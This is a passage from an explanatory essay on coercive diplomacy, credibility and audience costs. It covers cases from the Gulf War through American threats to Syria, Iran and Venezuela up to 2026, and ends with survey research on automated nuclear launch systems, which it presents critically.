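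In this account, the target's leaders also face a domestic audience. Haun points out that the timing and delivery of a threat affect how much a weak state's leader will suffer at home for conceding. Some leaders refuse at first and accept a limited attack to show their rivals that they did not give in easily. A televised ultimatum could therefore make it harder for a president to back down, but also more humiliating for the target to comply.

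### Force that costs too little

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) argues that American threats have a credibility problem. Since late in the Cold War, the United States has reduced the burden of using force by relying on volunteers, contractors, precision weapons, drones, allies and borrowed money. This makes it easy to threaten force even over an issue the government cares little about, so the threats are weak evidence of its resolve.

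The target may therefore be sure that the United States will bomb it but doubt that it will do more. Suppose the target would lose 0.4 from a few days of air strikes, 1.5 from a full war, and 1 from conceding. It will concede only if it sees at least a 55% chance that the strikes will lead to a full war. A larger audience cost could help here only if voters would punish the president for stopping at air strikes. They might not, since Shandler found that respondents accepted even brief cyberattacks as fulfilling a threat of force.

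Pfundstein Chamberlain finds that American compellent threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% of the time afterwards. Sechser reviews the book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* and points out that these figures come from only 11 Cold War cases and 8 later ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. No evidence shows that the nuclear threat Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made in 1953 ever reached China. Mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance, not American ships, stopped Syria's tanks in Jordan in 1970. The agreement North Vietnam signed after the American bombing of December 1972 was almost the same as one it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%. Haun also counts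 Syria in 1970 as a success, although he credits Jordan's defence and the threat of Israeli air power as well as American forces. Disagreement over so few cases can remove the whole trend, so the numbers are weak support for the cheap-threats argument.

Sechser also objects that if using force really demanded little of the United States, a target should expect it to keep fighting until it won. Pfundstein Chamberlain's own case studies suggest that air strikes demand little but long ground wars demand much more. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, and Muammar Qaddafi had no reason to doubt it. On this view, American signals clearly showed that the government had limited resolve.

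### Making the promise to stop believable

Cebul and his co-authors argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. A stronger challenger is more likely to win a war, but it can also more easily return with another demand. They think a strong state can compensate by building a reputation for leaving targets alone once they have complied.

They tested this in March 2018 by surveying 1,028 Americans, who acted as advisers in a crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens action if it does not. Experts in the scenario explain that the action would be provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

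The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide some other islands with Vietnam or had later pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused (the threat) and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in (the assurance). They also rated how firmly the United States should resist, on a four-point scale. The table shows the average effects.

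| | China has military superiority | China kept its agreement with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat | +0.40 | No clear effect |
| Belief in the assurance | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

The results support the claim that power weakens assurances and suggest that a state can show restraint without making its threats less believable. A reputation for restraint reduced respondents' willingness to resist by about 13%.

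But the experiment does not reproduce the puzzle. Chinese superiority made Americans less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that superiority could instead increase resistance if the threat were already highly believable, since more power would then add little to it. This is plausible for American threats against weak states, but they did not test the idea. Their respondents were also ordinary citizens of a superpower, who may have worried less about future demands than the government of a small country would.

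Steps that make a challenger's threat believable tend to undermine its promise not to punish a target that complies, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Sechser emphasizes demands in later crises, while Pauly focuses mainly on targets that expect to suffer the threatened punishment in the present crisis even if they comply. A target may think the challenger has already decided to attack. It may expect punishment over some other issue, or from an ally or legislature that the challenger's leader does not control. It may also fear that complying will reveal past misconduct and give the challenger a new reason to punish it.

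Such fears can be a particular problem when a democracy makes the threat. An elected president may not be able to promise that Congress will lift sanctions or that the next president will keep to the deal. Politicians who are independent enough to hold a president to a threat can also obstruct the president's assurances. In the 1980s South Africa faced pressure over both its nuclear weapons programme and apartheid, and its leaders concluded that giving way on the weapons programme would not relieve the sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions.

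In Libya, the United States and Britain dealt with this problem more successfully. Qaddafi suspected that they wanted to disarm him and then attack anyway, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq made him more suspicious. American and British officials excluded people who might have spoiled the deal. They showed Libya what they already knew about its nuclear purchases, so that it would reveal little by confessing. Qaddafi gave up his weapons programmes that December. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him, which must have made similar promises harder for others to believe.

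Pauly's evidence about Iraq after 1991 is stronger because some of it comes from private conversations. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and admitted inspectors, but it did not fully disclose what it had done. American forces later captured recordings in which Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. A government that wants better terms has reason to feign distrust when it talks to foreign negotiators, but Saddam had less reason to do so with his own advisers.

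### Iraq, 1990–1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, President George H. W. Bush committed himself to war as publicly as almost any democratic leader has. The United States demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally, and the United Nations imposed sanctions within days. In October Bush ordered the doubling of American forces in the region, and the Security Council later authorized a coalition of 34 countries to use force if Iraq had not left by January 15, 1991.

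Saddam probably believed that the Americans would attack, but according to Pfundstein Chamberlain, he doubted their staying power and expected them to "drop a few bombs and go home". This helps explain why he let the January deadline pass, but not why he refused in late February, when the coalition had been bombing his army for more than a month and was about to invade.

On the eve of the ground war, Saddam accepted a Soviet plan that gave him 21 days to withdraw from Kuwait and would have suspended the sanctions after that. Bush rejected it and gave him 48 hours. To leave that quickly, Iraq's army would have had to abandon its heavy weapons and prepared defences. Haun argues that Saddam refused because a humiliating flight would have exposed Iraq's southern border and encouraged his enemies at home. Shia and Kurdish Iraqis did revolt after the war, so the fear was reasonable.

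The Americans were not trying very hard to get an agreement. Haun writes that in the last days before the January deadline, the White House was more worried that Saddam would comply than that he would refuse. Compliance would have freed Kuwait but left his best troops, the Republican Guard, intact to threaten the region again. When a settlement seemed possible in February, the United States brought forward the ground offensive.

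Haun's explanation therefore fits the final refusal best. Fear of later demands may also have played a part, since Saddam could see that the coalition wanted to destroy his army as well as free Kuwait. Either way, making Bush's threat more credible would not have helped, because by February it was already fully credible and Saddam did not think his government could survive meeting the deadline.

### Serbia, 1999

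In early 1999 the United States and its NATO allies demanded that the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, withdraw most of his forces from Kosovo, a Serbian province with an ethnic Albanian majority, and accept a NATO force there. They threatened air strikes. Milošević refused, and NATO began bombing on March 24.

The demand on Yugoslavia was for control of homeland territory, which Haun expects a government to refuse. The proposed agreement also called for a meeting after three years to settle Kosovo's future, which might have led to independence. It would also have given NATO personnel free passage throughout Yugoslavia. A suspicious government could easily see these terms as preparation for further demands.

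Milošević also had reason to expect a short campaign. In December 1998 American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq for only four days. On the night the strikes on Serbia began, President Clinton said he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. This fits Sechser's point that American signals can be too clear. NATO had made its threat to bomb believable while openly limiting how far it would go.

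NATO's bombing lasted 78 days. Haun concludes that Milošević conceded once the expected economic damage from more bombing outweighed the political value of keeping Kosovo. He calls this a rigorous test of his argument because Serbia gave up homeland territory while it could still resist. The case suggests that demanding homeland territory makes coercion much harder but not impossible.

The terms had also improved by June. The settlement placed Kosovo under United Nations authority, limited the foreign troops to the province, and dropped the three-year timetable. Russia, which had opposed the bombing, was now urging Milošević to accept. He now stood to lose more by refusing and less by conceding, and we cannot tell from this one case which change mattered more. His earlier fears had some basis, since he lost power in October 2000 and Kosovo declared independence in 2008.

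NATO's leaders may have kept bombing partly because they had publicly committed themselves and failure would have been too damaging. If so, audience costs helped them carry out the threat but had not made it succeed in March.

### Haiti, 1994

Haiti's military rulers gave in to a more drastic demand than the one Milošević refused. Clinton wanted them to hand power back to the president they had overthrown. In July, the Security Council had authorized an invasion, and on September 15 Clinton told the rulers on television to leave or be forced out. Three days later, they accepted terms that former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and retired general Colin Powell had negotiated in Port-au-Prince.

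Haiti's rulers had strong evidence that the threat was real, whatever American voters thought of it. Planes carrying American paratroopers were already on their way when the rulers agreed, which puts the case close to the line between coercion and brute force. Haiti's small army could not have offered much resistance, so Haun's argument would also allow for a concession here.

The rulers could also leave power safely. The agreement gave them until October 15 to step down and provided for an amnesty. Their leader, General Raoul Cédras, left for Panama two days before the deadline, and the American government agreed to rent his houses in Haiti. The rent was the kind of side payment Sechser recommends, although it went to the general and not to the state.

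In terms of the numerical example, L was small for the men who had to decide, because conceding meant losing their positions but not their lives or freedom. They also had little reason to fear a second demand, since the United States could want little more from them once they had left office. Saddam and Milošević both meant to stay in power, so they would have had to face any further American demands.

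## American threats to Syria, Iran and Venezuela, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2026 American presidents publicly threatened Syria, Iran and Venezuela, even though more Americans opposed using force than supported it. These presidents had reason to fear that voters would punish them for carrying out a threat as well as for backing down.

Historians do not yet have the internal records of the three target governments, so they have to infer what those governments' leaders believed from what the leaders said and did, and from accounts by American officials who had reasons to portray them as reckless or insincere.

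### Syria, 2012–2013

On August 20, 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said he would change his calculations if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which he called a red line. Democracy Now!'s *Obama Threatens Military Action if Syria Uses Chemical Weapons* (2012) quotes him warning of "enormous consequences", but ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) points out that it was unclear what those would be.

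Snyder and Borghard discussed the threat that year in *Evading Invasion*, a post on Political Violence at a Glance. By then, the administration had narrowed the threat. After reports that Syria was moving its chemical weapons, officials spoke only of the weapons' use, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University research institute that summarized the post.

The warning failed to deter Syria. On August 21, 2013, Syrian forces killed more than 1,400 people with sarin near Damascus, by the American government's count. President Bashar al-Assad may have doubted that Obama would act or expected any strikes to be too small to matter.

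Ten days later, as *Syria, Threats of Force, and Constitutional War Powers* (2013) describes, Obama announced that he had decided on limited strikes and would ask Congress to approve them. He insisted that he could act without its approval. Before Congress voted, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over his chemical weapons. Russia, Syria's ally, took up the idea, and Syria accepted. By mid-September the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to destroy the stockpile.

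The United States therefore won a larger concession than Obama had asked for in 2012, without a strike. This looks like successful compellence and suggests that Syria took the second threat seriously, although Russian pressure may have mattered as much.

Assad also had some reason to expect that complying would end the matter. Obama wanted him to leave office, but the threatened strikes were a punishment for using chemical weapons. The disarmament plan relied on Assad's government to carry it out, so he could give up the weapons and stay in power.

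In Pew Research Center polls, about half of Americans opposed the strikes at the start of September and about three in ten supported them. Opposition then grew, and about two-thirds approved when Obama postponed the strikes to pursue the disarmament deal.

Critics of the theory see Obama's retreat as a case of a president breaking his word and pleasing the public by doing so. Fearon (2013) disagreed in a September post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. He argued that the test for an audience cost is whether the leader would have preferred never to make the threat, and that Snyder and Borghard were wrong to treat public support for a retreat as proof that there was no such cost. Fearon thought that Obama probably did regret the red line, and that he had already suffered some political damage for doing nothing about earlier chemical attacks.

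Both sides can claim the Syrian case, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 45% of voters would have approved of Obama's handling of Syria if he had never drawn the red line, 40% approved after he drew it and did not strike, and 30% would have approved if he had struck. Fearon would compare 45% with 40% and find an audience cost of five points. The critics would compare 40% with 30% and find that voters preferred the retreat. Both would be right, because an audience cost can exist and still be too small to make a president carry out a threat. No poll can measure the 45%, because Obama did draw the red line.

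Obama acted as though the commitment mattered. He and his advisers stressed the credibility of the red line in every press conference and congressional hearing, according to *Fighting for Credibility*. He also tried to spread the responsibility. He first described the line as American policy and later as the world's concern (PolitiFact 2013). Asking Congress to vote would also have made it share the blame for inaction. A post on Duck of Minerva concludes that he considered the political damage from breaking his word less serious than responsibility for a war in Syria.

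### Iran, 2025–2026

In the spring of 2025, President Trump gave Iran about two months to accept a new nuclear agreement and warned of military action if it refused. His negotiators came to demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment. Israel attacked in June, just after the two months ran out and two days before another round of talks. The White House said Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. Two days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

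The bombing was brute force, an attempt to destroy what Iran had refused to give up, and it only partly succeeded. Davenport (2026) writes in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium probably survived but became inaccessible.

*A month before Iran strikes, Trump told Iranian protesters help was on* (Madhani and Boak 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Trump threatened to attack Iran if its government killed protesters, and told the protesters that help was on the way. The government killed thousands of people, and Trump did not attack that month.

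In February Trump returned to the nuclear programme. The Media Line's *President Trump Gives Iran ‘10-15’ Days To Accept a Deal* quotes him giving Iran "10, 15 days, pretty much maximum", after which "bad things" would happen. He set a fairly clear deadline but left the punishment vague. He also said he was considering a limited strike. American officials wanted Iran to give up enrichment and to negotiate over its ballistic missiles, but Iran refused to discuss the missiles.

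Iran seems to have believed that an attack was possible. It had been attacked eight months earlier, and The Nation (Thailand)'s *Trump warns Iran of 'bad things' if no deal made* reports that it wrote to the United Nations that it would treat American bases in the region as targets if attacked. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport that Iran also offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. According to KiprInform, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that the president was "curious" why Iran had not conceded more with two American carrier groups nearby. One possible reason is that Iran expected the limited strike Trump had mentioned and thought it could survive that.

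The two sides met in Geneva on February 26. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke of "very good progress" but also told the Americans to drop their "excessive demands" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran urges US to drop 'excessive demands' to reach deal*, 2026). Oman, which was mediating, said a deal was within reach. American officials later said Iran had not been serious. The negotiators planned to meet again the following week (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but on February 28 the United States and Israel began a war by killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders.

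Trump kept making threats during the war, mostly to force Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. *Trump has delayed several deadlines for Iran* (Bedayn, 2026) lists these threats.

| Date of threat or delay | Trump's deadline |
|---|---|
| March 21 | Open the strait within 48 hours or lose power plants |
| March 23 | Strikes on power plants postponed for five days |
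| March 26 | Deadline moved to April 6 |
| April 5 | Deadline moved to 8 p.m. on April 7 |

On the last day, Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". That evening he agreed to a two-week ceasefire, although air strikes had hit two bridges and a train station before the deadline (Fortune (2026)).

Few democratic leaders have made such explicit threats, but Iran did not comply. By late March, according to the Arms Control Association, it was demanding more than it had before the war: reparations, the closure of American bases in the Gulf and the right to charge ships for using the strait.

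In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but by late July the ceasefire had broken down and they were attacking each other again (McCallion 2026, *Time To Abandon Coercion As America’s Default Strategy*). In November they were quietly negotiating (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By early December the talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait (ABC News 2026, *Iran live updates*).

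The Iranians had little reason to expect that compliance would protect them. An Iranian envoy told Bedayn that his government no longer trusted the Trump administration, because the United States had bombed Iran during two rounds of talks. He said Iran would accept only an end to the war "with guarantees that we won't be attacked again". He may have been bargaining, but his account of the bombings is accurate. On the first day of the war Trump also urged Iranians to seize control of their country, which gave its rulers reason to doubt that any nuclear concession would be enough. In a May survey cited by Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026), 48% of Americans were not confident that even their own government would keep to a deal.

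The American public did not want the war with Iran. The table combines polls from Quinnipiac University (*7 Out of 10 Voters Do Not Want the U.S. to Take*, 2026), Ipsos (*More Americans disapprove than approve of U.S. strikes against Iran*, 2026) and PBS News (*Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*, 2026) with averages from Brookings.

| Source | Date and subject | For | Against |
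|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | January, attacking Iran for killing protesters | 18% | 70% |
| Ipsos | February 28 to March 1, the first strikes | 27% | 43% |
| PBS News | March 2–4, military action in Iran | 44% | 56% |
| Brookings | Average of polls soon after the war began | 43% | 48% |
| Brookings | Average of polls in May | 38% | 58% |

The questions differed, so the rise from 18% to 44% does not mean that the war increased public support. PBS News found that support for military action had barely changed since January, before the attack.

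Voters seem to have punished Trump for the war more than for any retreat. His approval fell by more than three points between the start of the war and early June, to 40%, and Brookings attributes much of the public's anger to higher fuel prices and the lack of a clear plan. In polls compiled by the Jewish Virtual Library, 52% said in mid-May that the war had not been worth it, and 23% said it had. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The war was only one of several reasons for Trump's unpopularity, which was already growing before the war.

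None of these polls measured whether people minded the postponed deadlines. Party made no difference to the penalty in the 2019 experiment that used Trump's name, but when asked about the real war in the PBS News poll, 79% of Republicans approved of how he was handling Iran and 86% of Democrats disapproved.

The opposition was visible abroad. In March both houses of Congress rejected resolutions to limit the war, but a later one passed the House by 215 votes to 208, with four Republicans in favour. Schultz's theory predicts that such open dissent will encourage a target to resist. In *Trump Is Trapped in His YOLO War in Iran*, Shephard (2026) argued in August that Iran was bargaining hard because it could see the war raising prices and hurting Republicans before the elections. The newsletter Escalation Trap described American voters as the target of Iran's strategy, since disruption in the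 Gulf would raise their costs.

Iranian state media made the same point. Press TV's *Trump’s renewed threats against Iran reek of desperation* (2026) dismissed Trump's "manufactured deadlines" and claimed that he was running out of time politically. The article is propaganda and may not reflect what Iran's leaders thought in private. If it does, they were watching American politics as closely as audience cost theory requires, but they expected voters to push Trump towards a settlement.

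### Venezuela, 2025–2026

The American demands on Venezuela were less clear. The administration said it wanted to stop drug trafficking, but The New York Times found that oil had mattered more to Trump's decisions than earlier reports suggested, and that migration was another motive. In December Trump ordered a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers and said the build-up would continue until Venezuela returned oil, land and other assets to the United States.

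Trump made his clearest demand in a private telephone call in late November. He told President Nicolás Maduro to "resign right away" and save himself and those closest to him, according to *Miami Herald* sources quoted by Salon (2025). Maduro had a week to leave the country. A private ultimatum commits a president in front of voters only once the press reports it, which took a few days in this case.

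The military threat was much more visible. *A timeline of U.S. military escalation against Venezuela leading to Maduro's capture* (Finley, Toropin and Garcia Cano, 2026) describes how the American force grew from three destroyers in August to nearly a dozen ships and about 12,000 troops by mid-November. American forces attacked boats they said were carrying drugs, killing at least 115 people in 35 known strikes. In October Trump confirmed that he had authorized covert CIA action, and in late December the CIA attacked a dock with a drone.

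Maduro probably doubted that the Americans would come for him. Michael Elieson, who teaches at the US Army War College, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Venezuela* (2026) that the weakness of the American threats was their credibility, since nobody could doubt American capability. He cites a former Venezuelan army officer who said Maduro's Cuban advisers had persuaded him that the United States was bluffing. Some American officials also thought Maduro believed this. They took his dancing on state television to a recording of the words "No crazy war" as mockery of their threats, according to a *New York Times* account summarized in TheWrap's *Maduro’s ‘Regular Public Dancing’ Was a Factor in Trump’s Decision to Strike*.

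Maduro's other behaviour suggests he was less sure. He mobilized troops in November, began releasing political prisoners in December, and offered on New Year's Day to negotiate about drugs. In the November call with Trump, he had even said he would step down on certain conditions. According to StratNews Global, his conditions were a full amnesty for him and his family, an end to his case at the International Criminal Court, the removal of sanctions on more than 100 officials, and an interim government under his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. Trump rejected most of these during the call, which lasted less than 15 minutes.

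Maduro may therefore have refused as much because he doubted he would be safe after leaving as because he doubted the threat. Haiti's rulers had left in 1994 with an amnesty and rent for their houses. Maduro had an offer of safe passage, but no protection from prosecutors once he gave up office. He might also have set his conditions to delay, and we cannot tell whether he would have left if Trump had accepted them.

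On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas, captured Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. The threat had failed, since Maduro did not leave voluntarily. Morales-Arilla (2026) notes in the *Journal of Democracy* that the raid removed a leader whom sanctions and diplomatic pressure could not dislodge.

Coercion worked better on Maduro's successor, Delcy Rodríguez, who was at first defiant when she became interim president. The next day Trump said she would "pay a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro" if she did not do what was right. Within hours, according to Elieson, she privately told Secretary of State Marco Rubio, "We'll do whatever you need." By late January her government had released more than 260 political prisoners (Caracas Chronicles' *The Gruesome Lessons that Maduro’s Capture Teach the World* (2026)). By September Washington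 controlled Venezuela's oil revenues, and she had to ask a State Department official for permission to spend them, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted in Goddard's *Delcy Rodríguez Cashes In On Bargain With Trump* (2026).

Rodríguez had good reason to believe the threat, whatever American voters thought. Ellner (2026), in *Delcy Rodríguez is bending over backward to accommodate Washington*, attributes her turn toward Washington to the prospect of a second, more devastating attack. She also had more to gain from complying than Maduro did, because the United States let her stay in office, promised investment in the oil industry and gave her a meeting with Trump. Pérez (2026), in *After Maduro*, calls the American approach a project to manage the regime, not to build democracy. The demand that might remove her from power is the one for a free election. In late November the State Department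 was still urging a credible vote, and Venezuela had not set a date (Mann (2026), in *US Wants Credible Vote From Venezuela Talks*).

Americans opposed the operation beforehand, but support grew after it succeeded. In December, 22% supported overthrowing Maduro by force and 52% opposed it, according to RealClearPolling's *Initially Opposed, U.S. Action Gained Support After Maduro Capture*. A week after the raid, 40% supported his overthrow and 45% opposed it (YouGov, 2026). CBS News (2026) found that most Americans still thought Congress would have to approve any further military action there.

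Trump therefore seems to have gained support for the policy by carrying out the threat. Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026) argues that voters like leaders who look tough as long as they have to sacrifice little for it, and that most base their views of distant events on what politicians say, especially a president of their own party. The Venezuelan raid was over in a night. The war with Iran cost more and lasted much longer, and support for it fell. A president who expects a quick success may therefore ignore polls taken before the attack, so a target may be mistaken to rely on them.

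### Few cases and unusual presidents

These episodes show that a public threat by an elected president is not enough to make a target give in, and that voters may prefer the president to back down. They do not show how often either happens. They are well known because the threats led to attacks or embarrassment, and a warning that quietly worked would attract much less attention.

The Iranian and Venezuelan cases are not independent. Trump made both sets of threats within a year, and Madhani and Boak describe the attack on Iran as evidence that he had become much more willing to take risks. The success in Caracas eight weeks earlier may have contributed to that willingness. If so, the two cases are better evidence about one president and his advisers than about democracies.

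Obama drew the red line during his re-election campaign, but he was in his second term when Syria crossed it, and Trump was in his second term throughout the confrontations with Iran and Venezuela. Neither could run again by then, so voters could punish them only indirectly, through their parties, their influence in Congress and their reputations. A president facing re-election might have been more afraid both to back down in Syria and to go to war with Iran.

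We also cannot observe what would have happened without the public threats. Obama might never have considered strikes in 2013 if he had not drawn the line. Iran's offer in February 2026 did not satisfy Trump, but Iran might have offered less without his deadline.

### Retreats, surprise attacks and later threats

Commentators have argued for more than a decade about whether Obama's retreat made later American threats less credible. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons, yet many people remember the episode as a failure of American resolve. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explained to *The Economist*, in an article reposted on the blog ozardiplo (2023), that a president's choices have audiences far beyond the target, and that many of the people watching Obama already doubted his resolve.

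Responsible Statecraft (2023) rejects the argument for striking to protect credibility. It notes that Trump later bombed Syria, and considers those attacks useless and soon forgotten. If carrying out a threat leaves so little impression, backing down may not leave much of one either.

Critics have made the credibility argument more forcefully about Trump and Iran, because he retreated repeatedly. Reason's *Trump backs down from yet another empty threat to Iran* (2026) describes a cycle in which he threatens to resume the war, claims that Iran has backed down, and then becomes frustrated with Iran again. Soghom (2026) warns in *Trump’s repeated retreats risk weakening US deterrence and emboldening Iran* that the United States will have to convince allies and enemies that its red lines still mean something. The Washington Examiner's *Trump is burning his credibility on Iran* objects that he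 began negotiating before Iran had made any real concessions.

Repeatedly postponing deadlines could quickly make a threat less credible. Suppose Iran at first thinks Trump is equally likely to be serious or bluffing in his threat against its power plants. Suppose also that a serious president would postpone any given deadline half the time, while a bluffer would always postpone it. Trump announced three postponements between March 23 and April 5. After the third, Iran would put the chance that he is serious at 11%, down from 50%.

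However, the same president had attacked Iran in June 2025 and February 2026 while talks were under way. The June attack came within days of his saying he might take two weeks to decide. Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that his deadlines were little help in predicting when or whether he would attack.

According to the madman theory, a leader who seems erratic can make threats that nobody would believe from a sensible one. Raw Story's *'Madman' Trump alarms expert after backing down from 'infelicitous' threat* (2026) reports one scholar's alarm at this style after Trump announced a 20% toll on ships using the Strait of Hormuz in July and abandoned the idea a day later.

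Unpredictability can also weaken coercion when the target believes every threat. Suppose Iran would lose 100 from an attack and 40 from conceding. If it sees a 70% chance of attack when it refuses and a 10% chance when it concedes, it expects to lose 70 by refusing and 50 by conceding, so it concedes. If the president then seems more erratic and the two chances rise to 80% and 50%, Iran expects to lose 80 by refusing and 90 by conceding, so it refuses, even though it thinks an attack is more likely than before.

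The operation in Venezuela may have had a similar effect on other governments. Joshua Shifrinson, a specialist in international security at the University of Maryland, said in January that it undercut American claims of restraint and left foreign governments uncertain how Washington would use force. The United States seized Maduro less than two months before the February deadline, yet Iran's leaders still refused to give up enrichment or discuss their missiles. Rodríguez could comply and keep her office, but Iran's leaders were being asked to give up the weapons they would need if the Americans attacked anyway.

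## Automated threats as a way to commit

An audience cost penalizes a leader for backing down, but the leader can still choose to do so. Even a leader who expects to lose office for backing down will do it if carrying out the threat would be disastrous. Suppose a leader values winning a dispute at 1, would lose 2 by backing down, and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. This leader will back down if the target resists, and a target that understands this will resist. If a machine would carry out the threat without anyone's approval, the target could no longer count on the leader to back down.

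Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, treat automated nuclear launch as an unusually literal way of tying hands, comparable to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Public threats and heightened alerts still leave a person to decide whether to launch, whereas a computer will not hesitate unless it is programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

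People still have to build such a system, switch it on and choose not to override it. In the example, a leader who switches it on gains 1 if the target gives in and loses 100 if the target refuses. Switching it on is worthwhile only if the chance of a refusal or a malfunction is below about 1%. The target can work this out too, and may doubt that any leader would take the risk. Automation therefore moves the credibility problem to the earlier decision of whether to switch the system on.

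### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union developed a partly automated launch system during the Cold War, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Once active, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a human still took the final step. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

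Perimeter also dealt with a different problem, which was that a nuclear attack might kill Soviet leaders before they could retaliate. They had an obvious motive to retaliate, and the system would have allowed retaliation without them. It did not commit living leaders to a threat they would rather abandon, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest.

### A hypothetical invasion of Estonia

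Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating that more aggressive kind of threat makes it persuasive. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

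The table shows how automating the threat changed the answers of two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament.

| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change |
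| Support for defying the threat | down | no clear change | down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | up more than 13 points | up | no clear change |

In the first study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Total support for defying him stayed between 42% and 47%. Automation seems to have strengthened existing opposition more than it changed people's minds.

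The wording of the first study may have affected its results. A real system might include a way to override it, so in the second study Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The study of members of Parliament gave almost the opposite result. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. The sample was small, so a nine-point difference is only about ten people. Each politician read both versions in random order, which makes a small sample more informative but also makes the comparison obvious to participants.

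Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to work by making the threat more believable, so they need another explanation for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily accept a retreat from such an unprecedented threat.

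The study did not test either explanation; if the second is right, automation helped Russia by reducing its target's audience costs. NATO governments have publicly promised to defend Estonia, but Levendusky and Horowitz found in an earlier experiment that voters forgive a leader who backs down because of new information.

The politicians' estimates depended more on whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons at all than on whether the threat was automated. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that all respondents first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After this warning, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% on average. Their average estimate was 38.5% after the explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one.

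The results on accidents complicate the first study. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied Putin and by about 13 points if it complied. Complying therefore reduced the perceived risk by no more than it had without automation, so a target that cared only about this reduction would have had no new reason to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down, which makes sense if the target expects the challenger to switch the system off once the crisis is over.

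### Proving that the machine is on

Respondents could be sure that the system was on, but a real government seldom would be. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state is unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state could also gain by falsely claiming to have automated its weapons.

A leader could demonstrate the system or publicly announce that it was active. But a target that believes the announcement is relying on the leader's fear of being caught in a lie, which is much like an audience cost. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target does not have to be certain the system is real, since a reasonable chance might be enough to make it consider backing down. They call the effects they found, of 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest".

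Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that states should not build these systems, because automation could cause the nuclear war it is meant to avoid. Software fails, hackers might interfere with it, and its operators may trust it too much. Developers also have almost no real data on nuclear war for training an AI system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was an error. A fully automated system would have had nobody to make that judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz propose an international ban on automated nuclear launch, although they accept that compliance might be impossible to verify.

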